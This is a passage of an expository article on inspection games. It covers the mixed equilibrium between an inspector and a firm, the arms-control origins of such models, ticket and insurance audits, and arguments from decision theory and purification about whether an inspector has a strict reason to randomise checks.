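# Random inspections and audits: does an auditor need a strict reason to randomise?

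## The inspection game and its equilibrium

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party follows rules it could gain from breaking. The inspector lacks the resources to check everything, so a violation may go unnoticed. Tax authorities, customs services, agencies that verify arms-control treaties and transport companies that send out ticket inspectors all face this problem. Theorists usually call the second player the inspectee or the operator; in the example below, it is a firm.

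Inspection games differ from ordinary sampling because the inspected party plans its violations. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish them from quality control, where faults arise by accident, and from search problems such as a destroyer's hunt for a submarine, where the party in hiding does nothing illegitimate. A fixed schedule of checks may be adequate against accidents, but it is close to useless against a firm that knows the schedule, so most solutions of inspection games have the inspector check with some probability instead of always or never. It is less clear whether a rational inspector has any reason to follow such a solution.

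### Origins in arms control

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, dates the first serious attempts to model inspections to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of them. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Ordinary sampling theory did not fit because the inspected side might tamper with the population being sampled. Avenhaus and Krieger regard Dresher's model as probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature.

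Dresher's game was zero-sum, so one player's gain was the other's loss. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, retell it as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler, who knows how many inspections there will be and learns of each one as it happens. In 1966 Michael Maschler dropped the zero-sum assumption. This matters in practice because a detected violation can leave both sides worse off than if nobody had broken the rules. Maschler also let the inspector announce the inspection probabilities beforehand, an advantage the other side did not have.

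According to *Inspection games in arms control*, a 1996 survey by Avenhaus and four colleagues, most of the work until about 1968 concerned a test ban. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons then moved attention to material accountancy, in which inspectors compare the nuclear material in a plant's books with the material present and must decide whether measurement error explains the difference. After 1985, new treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons raised further problems. The standard survey, *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), lists auditing, accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance among the applications, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) adds tax auditing and fare evasion. However, Avenhaus and Krieger found no documented real use of the much-studied model of customs patrols,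 though they suspect that some uses remain confidential.

### The standard example

A firm has to follow a safety rule, and an inspector may or may not check whether it does. Each decides without knowing what the other has decided, and a check always uncovers any violation. In each cell of the table, the inspector's payoff comes first and the firm's second.

| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
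| **Inspector does not check** | 0, 0 | −20, 10 |
| **Inspector checks** | −2, 0 | −10, −40 |

A firm that complies gets 0 whether or not the inspector checks. A firm that violates gains 10 if the inspector doesn't check and loses 40 if the inspector catches it. The inspector's best outcome is compliance without a check, and checking a compliant firm lowers the inspector's payoff by 2. The inspector's worst outcome is an unchecked violation, at −20. A check only reduces that loss to −10, because some of the harm has already happened.

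These numbers are utilities, not sums of money. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004) sets out the usual assumption that a player prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The firm's −40 therefore means that it finds complying exactly as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of an unnoticed violation and a 20% chance of a caught one, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. No separate correction for risk is necessary, because a firm that disliked risk more would have different utilities for the same fine.

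People do not always choose as if they were maximising expected utility. Osborne cites experiments with large hypothetical prizes in which a significant fraction of subjects state preferences that no assignment of utilities can reproduce. Most of game theory still assumes that people maximise expected utility, and the difficulty with randomising arises under that assumption.

### No pair of definite actions is stable

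A pure strategy is a definite action. The inspector's pure strategies are "check" and "do not check", and the firm's are "comply" and "violate". A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as much expected utility as any alternative, given the other player's strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

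To find out whether the standard example has an equilibrium in pure strategies, it is enough to go through the four cells:

1. The inspector does not check and the firm complies. The firm can move from 0 to 10 by violating, so it will.
2. The inspector does not check and the firm violates. The inspector can cut the loss from −20 to −10 by checking.
3. The inspector checks and the firm violates. The firm can move from −40 to 0 by complying.
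4. The inspector checks and the firm complies. The inspector can save the 2 by staying at home, and this leads back to the first cell.

The inspector wants to check only a firm that violates, and the firm wants to violate only if it is not checked, so in every cell one of them wants to switch. Von Stengel describes this as a circular preference structure. The cycle depends on how each player ranks the outcomes, not on the exact payoffs, so the example is typical of a large class of games.

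### The mixed equilibrium

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. The textbook chapter *Mixed and Continuous Strategies* (Rasmusen, 2005) describes it as telling the player "what dice to throw in order to choose an action". Let $p$ be the probability that the inspector checks and $q$ the probability that the firm violates.

The firm's side comes first. Compliance gives it 0 whatever the inspector does. A violation gives it

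$$10(1-p) - 40p = 10 - 50p.$$

This is positive if $p$ is below 0.2, so the firm violates for certain, and negative if $p$ is above 0.2, so it complies for certain. The firm is willing to mix the two actions only at $p = 0.2$, where they are equally good.

For the inspector, the expected utilities of the two actions are

$$\text{check: } -2(1-q) - 10q = -2 - 8q, \qquad \text{no check: } -20q.$$

Checking and not checking are equally good when $12q = 2$, or $q = 1/6$. Checking is strictly better if the firm is more likely than this to violate, and not checking is strictly better if it is less likely.

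The pair $p = 0.2$, $q = 1/6$ is a Nash equilibrium because each player is indifferent between all mixtures and so cannot gain by deviating. It is also the only equilibrium. If the inspector checked with a probability above 0.2, the firm would always comply, so checking would be a waste and the inspector would prefer never to check. If the probability were below 0.2, the firm would always violate, and the inspector would prefer to check every time. Neither case is an equilibrium, so $p$ must be 0.2. The same argument applied to the firm shows that $q$ must be 1/6.

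In equilibrium the firm's expected utility is 0, the same as it would get by always complying. The inspector's is −20/6, or about −3.33. The firm complies and is not checked two times out of three. Checks reduce violations in this equilibrium but do not eliminate them. An unchecked violation occurs in about 13% of cases, and these cases account for most of the inspector's loss. The inspector catches a violation in only about 3% of cases.

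### General formulas

The same steps work for any payoffs with the same cyclical structure. Let the firm gain $g$ from an unchecked violation and lose $\ell$ from a caught one, with compliance at 0. Let the inspector lose $c$ by checking a compliant firm, $h$ from an unchecked violation and a smaller amount $k$ from a caught one, with unchecked compliance at 0. Then

$$p^* = \frac{g}{g+\ell}, \qquad q^* = \frac{c}{c+h-k},$$

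and the inspector's expected utility is $-hq^*$. With the figures above, $p^* = 10/50$ and $q^* = 2/12$.

The inspector's probability $p^*$ depends only on the firm's payoffs, because $p^*$ is the probability of checking that makes the firm *indifferent*, meaning that its two actions have equal expected utility. Likewise, the firm's probability $q^*$ depends only on the inspector's payoffs. If checking a compliant firm costs the inspector 4 instead of 2, the inspector still checks with probability 0.2, but the firm's probability of violating rises from 1/6 to 2/7. A heavier penalty on the firm lowers the rate of checks and leaves the rate of violations unchanged.

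Rasmusen points out two further properties. First, multiplying all of one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the equilibrium, so the calculation never compares the firm's units with the inspector's. Second, the formulas produce an answer even when no mixed equilibrium exists. If a caught violation still left the firm 5 better off than compliance, equating the firm's payoffs would give an inspection probability of 2. A probability above one indicates that the best responses no longer cycle, in this case because the firm does best to violate whatever the inspector does.

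The cycle also depends on checking being costly. Avenhaus analyses a treaty inspection in which verification costs the inspector nothing and raises no false alarms but may miss a violation. The inspected State then behaves legally if the chance of missing a violation is below $1/(1+g/\ell)$ in the notation used here. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, this limit is 0.8, so a detection probability above 0.2 is enough to deter, the same threshold as in the standard example. The inspector can therefore verify every time. If false alarms are possible and costly to both sides, consistently legal behaviour is no longer an equilibrium, and the equilibrium is mixed again.

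Avenhaus also applies the one-shot game to ticket inspection in Munich. A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare $f$, a fare dodger who is inspected pays the fine $b$, and each inspection costs the transport association $e$. In equilibrium the association inspects a passenger with probability $f/b$, so if the fine is twenty times the fare, it inspects one passenger in twenty. Passengers dodge with probability $e/b$, and at this rate the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspections. The fine appears in both probabilities only because the association collects it.

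Avenhaus says, without printing the figures, that Munich's actual controls roughly matched the formula for the inspection rate. The revenue did not match, and in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to controls that were not purely random, because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work. He also blames inspection plans that took too little account of how widely passengers differ in when and how often they travel. This rough comparison from one city hardly tests the theory, but it shows that an inspection rate can roughly match the formula even when the people it is meant to deter can see the checks coming.

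### The inspector's indifference

Tax authorities and other auditors sometimes choose at random whom to check. Rasmusen mentions that the US Internal Revenue Service selects some tax returns for audit this way. In the equilibrium, the inspector checks with probability exactly 0.2 but has no strict reason to randomise. When the firm violates with probability 1/6, checking yields −2 − 8/6, about −3.33, and not checking yields −20/6, also about −3.33. The inspector therefore does equally well by always checking, never checking, or checking with any probability in between, including 0.2.

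Rasmusen calls this a more troubling objection to mixed strategies than the familiar complaint that people do not really act at random. The equilibrium requires the inspector to choose one particular probability, though the inspector has no reason to prefer it to any other. The equilibrium is also fragile. If the firm expected a check with probability 0.19, a violation would be worth 0.5 to it and it would certainly violate, while at 0.21 it would certainly comply. As long as the firm keeps to its equilibrium probability of 1/6, the inspector loses nothing by switching to either 0.19 or 0.21.

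In equilibrium, the inspector does equally well by checking or not checking. The firm's uncertainty about the inspector's decision sustains this equilibrium, since a firm that could foresee the decision would exploit it. But the inspector does not have to randomise for the firm to be uncertain. The firm chooses without seeing the inspector's choice, so a private decision to check or not cannot change what the firm does. This leaves open why the inspector should randomise at all.

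## Why expected utility gives no strict reason to randomise

An inspector who maximises expected utility never has a strict reason to randomise, in equilibrium or out of it, because some definite action does at least as well as any mixture, whatever the inspector believes about the firm. The proof is short and shows which assumptions a defender of randomising has to give up.

### A mixture is worth the average of its parts

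Suppose the inspector believes that the firm will violate with probability $q$, which need not be the equilibrium value. An inspector who checks with probability $p$ then gets the average of the values of checking and not checking, weighted by $p$ and $1-p$:

$$V(p) = p(-2-8q) + (1-p)(-20q) = -20q + p(12q-2).$$

For any fixed $q$, this is a straight line in $p$, so it is highest at either $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ unless it is flat. It is flat only at $q = 1/6$.

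| Believed violation rate | Always check | Check with probability 0.2 | Never check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | −3.28 | −3.216 | −3.20 |
| 1/6 | −3.33 | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| 0.17 | −3.36 | −3.392 | −3.40 |
| 0.5 | −6 | −9.2 | −10 |

An inspector who believes the firm violates with probability 0.17 does strictly best by always checking, while one who believes the probability is 0.16 does strictly best by never checking. Whatever the inspector believes, checking with the equilibrium probability of 0.2 is never better than both. The expected utility lost by checking with that probability is tiny when the believed probability of violation is close to 1/6. The loss is only 0.032 at a believed probability of 0.17, but 3.2 at 0.5.

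The philosopher Thomas Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, states the argument for any number of actions. Let $V$ assign a value to every option, randomised options included. $V$ is convex if, for any two options $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ and any weight $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$V(t\delta_1 + (1-t)\delta_2) \le tV(\delta_1) + (1-t)V(\delta_2).$$

If $V$ is convex, a mixture is never worth more than the probability-weighted average of the values of its parts. Every randomised option is a mixture of definite actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no randomised option beats the best definite action. Expected utility is linear, so it satisfies this condition with equality. Randomising can therefore be strictly better only if $V$ is not convex.

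Icard's opening example presents the same problem from the firm's side. A driver at an empty crossing would like to ignore the stop sign but thinks there is a small chance that a patrol officer is watching. Whether to stop depends on the inconvenience of stopping and the expected fine, and tossing a coin changes neither.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that using a coin to settle a tie adds to the number of tied options. At a believed rate of 1/6, the inspector started with two equally good actions and can now also choose any probability between 0 and 1. The theory permits any of these choices but does not explain why people so often want a *fair* coin.

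Zollman also links the result to the value of information. An agent who chooses a mixture chooses to know less about their own action than they could. In classical decision theory an agent should never give anything up to avoid free information, so it would be odd if this kind of ignorance were worth having.

### What the argument assumes

The calculation needs a single prior, one definite probability that the firm will violate. Icard grants that people often lack the time or knowledge to form one. For such cases, he advises taking an option that involves a coin toss if it looks best when time to think runs out. A footballer taking a penalty may be unable to outguess the goalkeeper, but choosing a side at random secures at least an even chance of sending the ball the other way. This is a sensible rule for someone who has to stop thinking, but it gives no reason to expect that more thought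 would still favour the coin.

The argument also assumes that expected utility averages linearly and that a check has the same utility whether the inspector chose it or drew it by lot. An inspector with two equally suspect firms and time to check only one might object that only a lottery treats them both fairly. Zollman discusses a father in a similar position, who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert. If fairness matters, "checked after a fair draw" and "checked" are different outcomes, and the inspector has a strict reason to draw lots. But that reason comes from valuing the procedure and has nothing to do with keeping a firm guessing. The reason may not last, because after the coin toss the disappointed child can ask for another.

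When inspections repeat, an inspector who forgets nothing relevant still can't do better by randomising afresh every month than by following the best fixed plan. Icard invokes Kuhn's theorem here. It implies that, for such an inspector, a single random draw at the start, among complete deterministic plans such as "check in March, and again in April if March turned up a fault", can produce any pattern of behaviour that step-by-step draws can. The averaging argument then applies to whole plans, so the best plan does at least as well as the mixture. The theorem fails for agents with limited memory.

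Finally, the argument requires that the firm's behaviour not depend on how the inspector chooses. In the formula for $V(p)$, $q$ stays the same as $p$ varies. A firm that learnt the inspection probability before acting would adjust to it, so $q$ would change with $p$ and $V(p)$ would no longer be a straight line. This happens under commitment, where the inspector announces a binding probability in advance. Icard gives the example of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who sees your probabilities before moving, where it is best to play each action with equal probability.

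Opponents who cannot observe the inspector's choice but can predict it well are harder to classify. The inspector's inclination to stay at home may itself be evidence that the firm has foreseen it and will violate. Several philosophers argue that randomising is rational in such cases. Zollman accepts that a coin can help but denies that the inspector's own uncertainty is the reason, since an agent who could choose a definite action that nobody else could predict would be just as well off.

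### Should a Bayesian play the equilibrium at all?

The averaging argument takes the inspector's belief as given. In 1982 *Management Science* carried a dispute about where such beliefs should come from. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) asked what happens to game theory if probabilities express a person's degrees of belief. The paper (reprinted as a book chapter in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) opens with a passage in which the field's founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, set subjective probability aside and insist on long-run frequency.

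Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, summarises Kadane and Larkey's view that a player should maximise expected utility given the player's own probabilities for the other side's moves, and that no principle of Bayesian rationality dictates those probabilities. They treat the opponent's goals, the opponent's rationality and the opponent's beliefs about the player's rationality as empirical questions. On this view, rational players therefore need not reach a Nash equilibrium.

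On this view the inspector has no special reason to follow the equilibrium. The inspector should estimate $q$ from evidence such as the firm's record and the behaviour of similar firms, then inspect the firm if the estimate is above 1/6 and stay at home if it is below.

John Harsanyi, a leading game theorist of the time, disagreed. His comment (1982) defends equilibrium and similar solution concepts as an account of how to act rationally in a game where all the players expect each other to be rational. He argued that rejecting these concepts throws away information, because a player knows that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that even when players expect less than full rationality, the theory can help them form reasonable expectations.

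In the standard example, this information would determine the estimate. An inspector who estimated a violation rate of 0.3 would plan to check for certain. A firm that could reconstruct this reasoning would then comply, so the estimate would be wrong. If both sides know the payoffs and can follow each other's reasoning, the equilibrium rate of 1/6 is the only estimate consistent with that reasoning.

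But this only settles what the inspector should believe. With a belief of 1/6, every inspection probability is equally good, so Harsanyi's inspector is indifferent. Kadane and Larkey's inspector has a strict reason either to inspect or not to inspect, unless their belief happens to be exactly 1/6. Neither approach gives a strict reason to randomise. *On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* (1983), a later note in the same journal, called the two approaches "virtually first cousins", and they agree at least on this point.

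In practice, Kadane and Larkey's advice is easier to follow, since an agency usually knows more about past violations than about a firm's payoffs. Its weakness is that if the agency always checks the firms above a cutoff, firms may learn the rule. Kadane and Larkey themselves remark that the difference between single and repeated play matters more under the subjective view than in conventional game theory. A belief based on last year's records is a good guide to this year's firms only if the firms have not worked out how the agency uses those records.

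### Hedging against an unknown probability

Under some rival theories of rational choice, randomising can be strictly better than every definite action. One group of these theories represents an agent's uncertainty by a range of probabilities instead of a single prior.

Suppose an inspector knows that a firm is breaking a rule at one of two sites but has time to visit only one. Based on the evidence, the probability that it is site A is between 0.2 and 0.7, and the inspector cannot narrow the range further. Zollman uses the same range for a traveller who does not know the exact chance of a delayed flight, and he examines a rule called Γ-maximin ("gamma-maximin"). Under this rule, the agent finds each option's lowest expected utility across the range of probabilities and picks the option whose lowest value is highest.

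Write $\theta$ for the probability that the violation is at site A, and let a catch be worth 1 and a miss 0.

- Visiting A catches the violation with probability $\theta$, which could be as low as 0.2.
- Visiting B catches it with probability $1-\theta$, which could be as low as 0.3.
- Tossing a fair coin catches it with probability $\tfrac12\theta + \tfrac12(1-\theta) = 0.5$, whatever $\theta$ is.

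A fair coin is therefore strictly better than either visit, and better than any biased coin. If the inspector visits A with probability $m$, the guaranteed chance of a catch is $0.3 + 0.4m$ for $m$ up to one half and $0.8 - 0.6m$ beyond it, so it peaks at 0.5 when $m$ is one half. The averaging argument does not apply to this rule because the rule is not convex. The fair coin guarantees 0.5, while the average of the two visits' guaranteed values is 0.25.

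An expected-utility maximiser would have to settle on a single value for $\theta$. At $\theta = 0.45$, the middle of the range, this inspector would go to B and expect to catch the violation with probability 0.55. Tossing the coin lowers that probability but protects the inspector against being badly wrong about $\theta$.

This protection depends on A and B being bad choices in different circumstances. In the standard example they are bad in the same circumstances, because checking, not checking and every mixture of them get worse as the violation rate rises. The worst case is therefore always the top of the range. If the inspector can say only that $q$ lies between 0.1 and 0.4, the lowest values are −5.2 for checking and −8 for not checking, with every mixture in between, so the inspector should always check. If the range is 0.05 to 0.15, the lowest values are −3.2 and −3, so the inspector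 should never check. Γ-maximin thus leads to the same choice as expected utility with the most pessimistic $q$, with a tie only if the range ends at exactly 1/6. Even an inspector who knows nothing about $q$ should always check, because at $q = 1$ checking gives −10 and not checking gives −20.

So imprecise probabilities can justify randomising over *where* to look, but in this game they can't justify randomising over *whether* to look. An inspector choosing among sites, files or dates is closer to the first case, provided they are fairly sure there is something to find.

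It is less clear whether people use random devices this way. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, studied a related question about laboratory experiments, which often pay subjects for one decision picked at random. Subjects who dislike unknown probabilities could use the random pick to hedge, but only if they consider all their decisions together. About half of these subjects did so, and the rest took each decision in isolation.

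### Risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the single prior and gives up linear averaging. Zollman explains her theory by first rewriting ordinary expected utility. Start with the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak lets the agent transform these probabilities by a function $r$. With a worst, a middle and a best outcome, the risk-weighted expected utility is

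$$u(\text{worst}) + r(P_{\text{middle or best}})\,[u(\text{middle})-u(\text{worst})] + r(P_{\text{best}})\,[u(\text{best})-u(\text{middle})].$$

If $r(x) = x$, this is ordinary expected utility. An agent with $r(x) < x$ gives less weight to improvements and is risk-averse, while an agent with $r(x) > x$ is risk-seeking.

Zollman's example has two actions and two states with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The first action yields −10 in the unlikely state and 2 in the likely one, and the second yields 10 and −2. For a risk-seeking agent with $r(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the actions are worth about 1.38 and 1.79. Choosing the first action with a probability of about 0.517 and the second otherwise is worth about 2.42, more than either action alone.

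Unlike Γ-maximin, this theory can produce a strict preference for randomising in the standard example. An inspector with $r(x) = \sqrt{x}$ who believes that the firm violates with probability 0.2 values never checking at about −2.11 and always checking at about −2.84. The same inspector values checking with probability 0.31 at about −2.07, and so has a strict but small reason to randomise.

It has two limits as a defence of random inspections. The probability of 0.31 depends on the inspector's own belief, payoffs and taste for risk, whereas the equilibrium probability of 0.2 depends on what the firm stands to gain and lose, so an inspector who randomises for Buchak's reason would match the equilibrium only by chance. More seriously, the inspector has to like risk, and a body set up to prevent accidents is presumably averse to it. If $r$ is a convex function such as $x^2$, which describes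 an agent averse to risk, the whole valuation is convex in Icard's sense and no mixture can be strictly best.

Cautious agents can want to randomise under Γ-maximin, and risk-seeking agents can want to under Buchak's theory. Zollman concludes that an agent's attitude to risk has no robust connection to a preference for randomising, so an inspector's caution alone does not justify a random schedule.

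### Regret once the draw is known

Zollman's main objection applies to any theory under which an agent strictly prefers a mixture to one of the actions in it. If the agent tosses a coin and the coin selects that action, the agent is now worse off by its own standards, although it has only learnt the result. It would rather not have known, and would now like to toss again.

In the two-site case, suppose the coin sends the inspector to A. Before the toss, the inspector had a guaranteed 0.5 chance of a catch. The guarantee is now 0.2, which is lower than the 0.3 from going to B, so the inspector wishes they had gone straight to B instead of tossing the coin. If the coin selects B, the inspector has no wish to go to A but would still prefer another toss. An inspector who acted on these preferences would keep tossing and never inspect either site. Buchak's agent has the same problem. In Zollman's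 example, an agent who draws the first action will wish they had chosen the second outright.

In classical theory, an inspector who randomises is indifferent between the options, so she has no reason to regret the result of the draw. A theory that provides a strict reason to randomise lacks this consistency between the decision before the draw and the decision after it. According to Zollman, several proponents of imprecise probabilities reject Γ-maximin for broadly this reason and favour other rules.

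Zollman's traveller could ask a friend to toss the coin and book the flight without reporting the result, but an inspector can't avoid learning the result, because whoever carries out the inspection has to know where to go.

One possible answer is that the inspector should judge the plan as a whole and then stick to it. This is a respectable view of rational planning, and people do stick to plans they would not choose afresh at every step. But the view needs a reason for sticking to the plan when another option looks better. If the reason is that the agency requires inspectors to follow the draw, then the agency's rule keeps the inspections random, and the inspector's own preference for the coin no longer explains why they are random.

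### Firms that dislike unknown audit odds

Firms' attitudes to unknown probabilities may matter more than the inspector's. Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. An ambiguity-averse person avoids gambles with unknown odds. If firms are ambiguity-averse, an inspector may deter more violations by keeping the inspection rate secret.

Lang and Wambach (2008), in *The fog of fraud*, develop this idea for insurance claims. They begin by observing that few insurers publish their audit rates, although earlier theory recommended doing so. One insurance executive told them that publishing detailed figures would be bad publicity and might tempt more customers to attempt fraud.

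In their model, a customer who knows the audit rate refrains from fraud if it is at least $g/(g+\ell)$, the same threshold as in the standard example. If the rate is secret, an ambiguity-averse customer suspects the worst and treats a true rate of $p$ as if it were $(1-a)p + a$, where $a$ reflects the amount of ambiguity and the customer's dislike of it. A firm in the standard example with $a = 0.1$ would comply at a true rate of about 0.11 instead of 0.2. Lang and Wambach obtain a similar result with a second model of ambiguity aversion, so it does not depend on this formula. But the formula also implies that a firm with $a = 0.2$ would comply even if nobody ever checked, which is hard to believe of a firm that has gone a few years without a visit.

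Secrecy also has a drawback for the insurer. In the full version of the model, insurers have either low or high audit costs, customers cannot tell which, and an insurer that has not committed itself decides whether to audit after the claims have arrived. Some fraud then always remains, whereas an announced audit rate can eliminate it. Lang and Wambach do find cases in which insurers prefer secrecy. Apart from those where costs are so high that nobody audits, these cases all have a deterrent rate above one half, and the low-cost insurers' audit costs must be small relative to the fines they collect. The deterrent rate in the standard example is only 0.2, so insurers would not gain from secrecy on these grounds.

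Secrecy does not require anyone to randomise either. In the equilibria where secrecy is worthwhile, low-cost insurers audit every claim and high-cost insurers audit none. Customers are uncertain only because they do not know which kind of insurer they have. In the published version of *The fog of fraud*, Lang and Wambach (2013) add that competition does not force insurers to reveal this information. They also consider the finding relevant to tax enforcement.

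In *Ambiguity and enforcement*, Calford and DeAngelo test a similar question in the laboratory. In their theory, an agency that wants to prevent violations should hide its allocation of checks from people who dislike uncertainty and reveal it to people who like it. An agency that relies on fines for revenue should do the opposite.

In their model, traffic police divide their monitoring between two roads, and a driver can speed on either road or not at all. The model needs two roads because secrecy would fail with only one. Police who were monitoring more than enough to deter speeding would do better to cut back to the level that just deters it and announce that level. Drivers could therefore infer from silence that monitoring was no higher than that, and might speed. With two roads, a driver can know the total amount of monitoring and still be unsure how the police have divided it.

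In the experiment, 182 Purdue University students played the two roles under neutral labels. In some rounds the drivers saw the monitoring on each road, and in others they saw only the total. Hiding the division made drivers more cautious when monitoring was light and speeding was a good bet, but bolder when monitoring was heavy and speeding was a bad bet. Preventing speeding takes heavy monitoring, so police who wanted to prevent it did better to reveal the division, and they chose to in about 74% of the relevant rounds. Calford and DeAngelo cannot tell whether individual drivers changed their attitude between the two situations or whether cautious and reckless drivers appeared in different parts of the data, but either explanation counts against relying on secrecy to deter.

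Salmon and Shniderman (2019), in *Ambiguity in criminal punishment*, found another drawback in an experiment framed as tax compliance. Subjects responded to a change in the probability of punishment much as the standard model predicts when they knew the probability, but hardly responded when it was ambiguous. An agency that keeps its inspection rate secret may therefore deter hardly any more people by inspecting more often.

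## Accounts that explain the mixture without deliberate randomising

In the standard example, the firm has to be unsure whether a check is coming, but the inspector can know. Game theorists have used this difference to explain mixed equilibria in which nobody randomises deliberately. Every inspector takes a definite action, and the probability of 0.2 describes how private costs vary, what the firm believes, or what share of inspectors check. All these accounts explain why checks look random to firms, but that does not settle whether they give an audit body a reason to use a random device.

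### Purification

John Harsanyi offered the best-known account in 1973. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, credits him as the first to break away from the idea of explicit randomising. Harsanyi supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly and independently, and that only that player knows their exact values. Each player then almost always has a single best action, but the choice looks random to the other players, who can't see the variation. As the variation shrinks, the frequencies of the actions approach the probabilities in the mixed equilibrium. This result is called purification because pure strategies replace the mixture.

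In the standard example, the inspector's payoff from catching a violation is −10. Suppose 8 of this loss is harm already done and 2 is the cost of the check. Now let the cost $c$ vary from case to case, uniformly between 1 and 3, and let the firm's gain $g$ from an unchecked violation vary uniformly between 9 and 11. Only the inspector knows $c$, and only the firm knows $g$. All other payoffs stay the same.

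If firms violate at rate $q$, checking is worth $-c-8q$ to the inspector and not checking is worth $-20q$. The inspector therefore checks whenever $c$ is below $12q$. If inspectors check at rate $p$, a violation is worth $g(1-p)-40p$ to the firm, which violates whenever $g$ is above $40p/(1-p)$. The rates follow from how often the cost and the gain fall on the right side of these cutoffs:

$$p = \frac{12q-1}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{2}\left(11-\frac{40p}{1-p}\right).$$

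Substituting one equation into the other gives $2p^2-307p+65=0$, whose only root between 0 and 1 is about 0.212. The violation rate is then about 0.119. The inspector checks when the cost is below 1.42, and the firm violates when its gain is above 10.76. The table shows the results of the same calculation for narrower ranges.

| Cost of a check | Firm's gain | Inspector checks if cost is below | Firm violates if gain is above | Rate of checks | Rate of violations |
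|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 9 to 11 | 1.424 | 10.763 | 0.212 | 0.119 |
| 1.9 to 2.1 | 9.9 to 10.1 | 1.940 | 10.068 | 0.201 | 0.162 |
| 1.99 to 2.01 | 9.99 to 10.01 | 1.994 | 10.007 | 0.200 | 0.166 |
| Exactly 2 | Exactly 10 | none | none | 0.200 | 0.167 |

With the widest ranges, violations are well below the original 1/6. Inspectors carry out about a fifth of possible checks, those with the lowest costs, so the inspector who is just willing to check has a cost of 1.42, below the average of 2, and needs fewer violations to make the check worthwhile.

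An inspector with a cost of 1.2 gains about 0.22 by checking instead of staying at home, and one with a cost of 2 would lose about 0.58 by checking. Only an inspector whose cost is exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, and this has probability zero. Purification therefore deals with the complaint that the inspector can drift away from the equilibrium without losing anything, because almost every departure from the rule lowers the inspector's payoff.

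The gain from checking may be small, though. When the cost of a check lies between 1.9 and 2.1, no inspector gains more than 0.04 by checking. Such a narrow range also requires inspectors to have very accurate beliefs about the violation rate, since an inspector who puts it at 0.158 never checks, while one who puts it at 0.175 always does. When the cost lies between 1 and 3, the corresponding beliefs are 0.083 and 0.25, so an error of one percentage point changes the rate of checks only modestly. Purification therefore describes real inspectors most convincingly when their private costs vary a good deal, but the rates then differ noticeably from the textbook equilibrium.

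The theorem covers almost all games in which each player chooses once from a finite list of actions, but not every game played over several periods. This matters for inspections because most inspectors visit the same firms more than once.

### A card can do the work of a coin

The mathematicians Richard Bellman and David Blackwell had already noticed that private information can replace a random device. In their RAND Corporation paper *On Games Involving Bluffing* (1950), they analysed simplified forms of poker. Experience suggested that players would need mixed strategies, and they recorded their "considerable surprise" at finding games in which both players could use pure ones.

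In one of these games, two players each put one unit into the pot and receive a card, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first player either folds, losing the unit, or bets an amount $a$. The second player then folds or matches the bet, and if he matches it, the higher card wins. In the solution, the second player folds any card below $a/(a+2)$ and matches with any higher card. The first player folds any card below $(a/(a+2))^2$ and bets with any higher card.

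If the bet is 2, the second player matches with cards above 1/2 and the first player bets with cards above 1/4. The first player's bets with cards between 1/4 and 1/2 are bluffs, since they win only if the second player folds. The second player can't tell a bluff from a strong hand, even though the first player follows a fixed rule without randomising.

However, the rule gives the first player no strict reason to bluff. A bluff is equally likely to win 1 or lose 3, so it is worth −1 on average, the same as folding. The first player is therefore indifferent with every card below 1/2 and could equally well bluff with the lowest quarter of the cards and fold the next quarter. For Harsanyi's inspector, a low cost is itself a reason to check, whereas a weak card only determines when the first player bluffs.

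Bellman and Blackwell also report that, under mild assumptions, a player in such games can approximate any mixed strategy with a pure one, because the deal supplies the necessary randomness. In 1983 Aumann and four colleagues proved a much more general result in *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies*. Under fairly weak conditions on what the players know, any player can replace a mixed strategy with a pure one that gives everyone almost the same expected payoff, whatever the other players do.

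The private information can be unrelated to inspections. An inspector could visit a firm whenever the last two digits on the morning's first invoice are below 20. If the digits are evenly spread and the firm can't see them, this has the same effect as a random draw with probability 0.2, and the inspector is still indifferent between visiting and not visiting. The rule is formally a pure strategy, but in practice the invoice serves as a random device.

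### The firm's belief

Aumann extended Harsanyi's reasoning by dropping the variations in payoff. In his view, a mixture can simply describe what other people believe about a player's action. His example is matching pennies, in which two people each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each player knows what he will do, gives probability 1/2 to each of the other's actions, and knows that the other is equally unsure about him.

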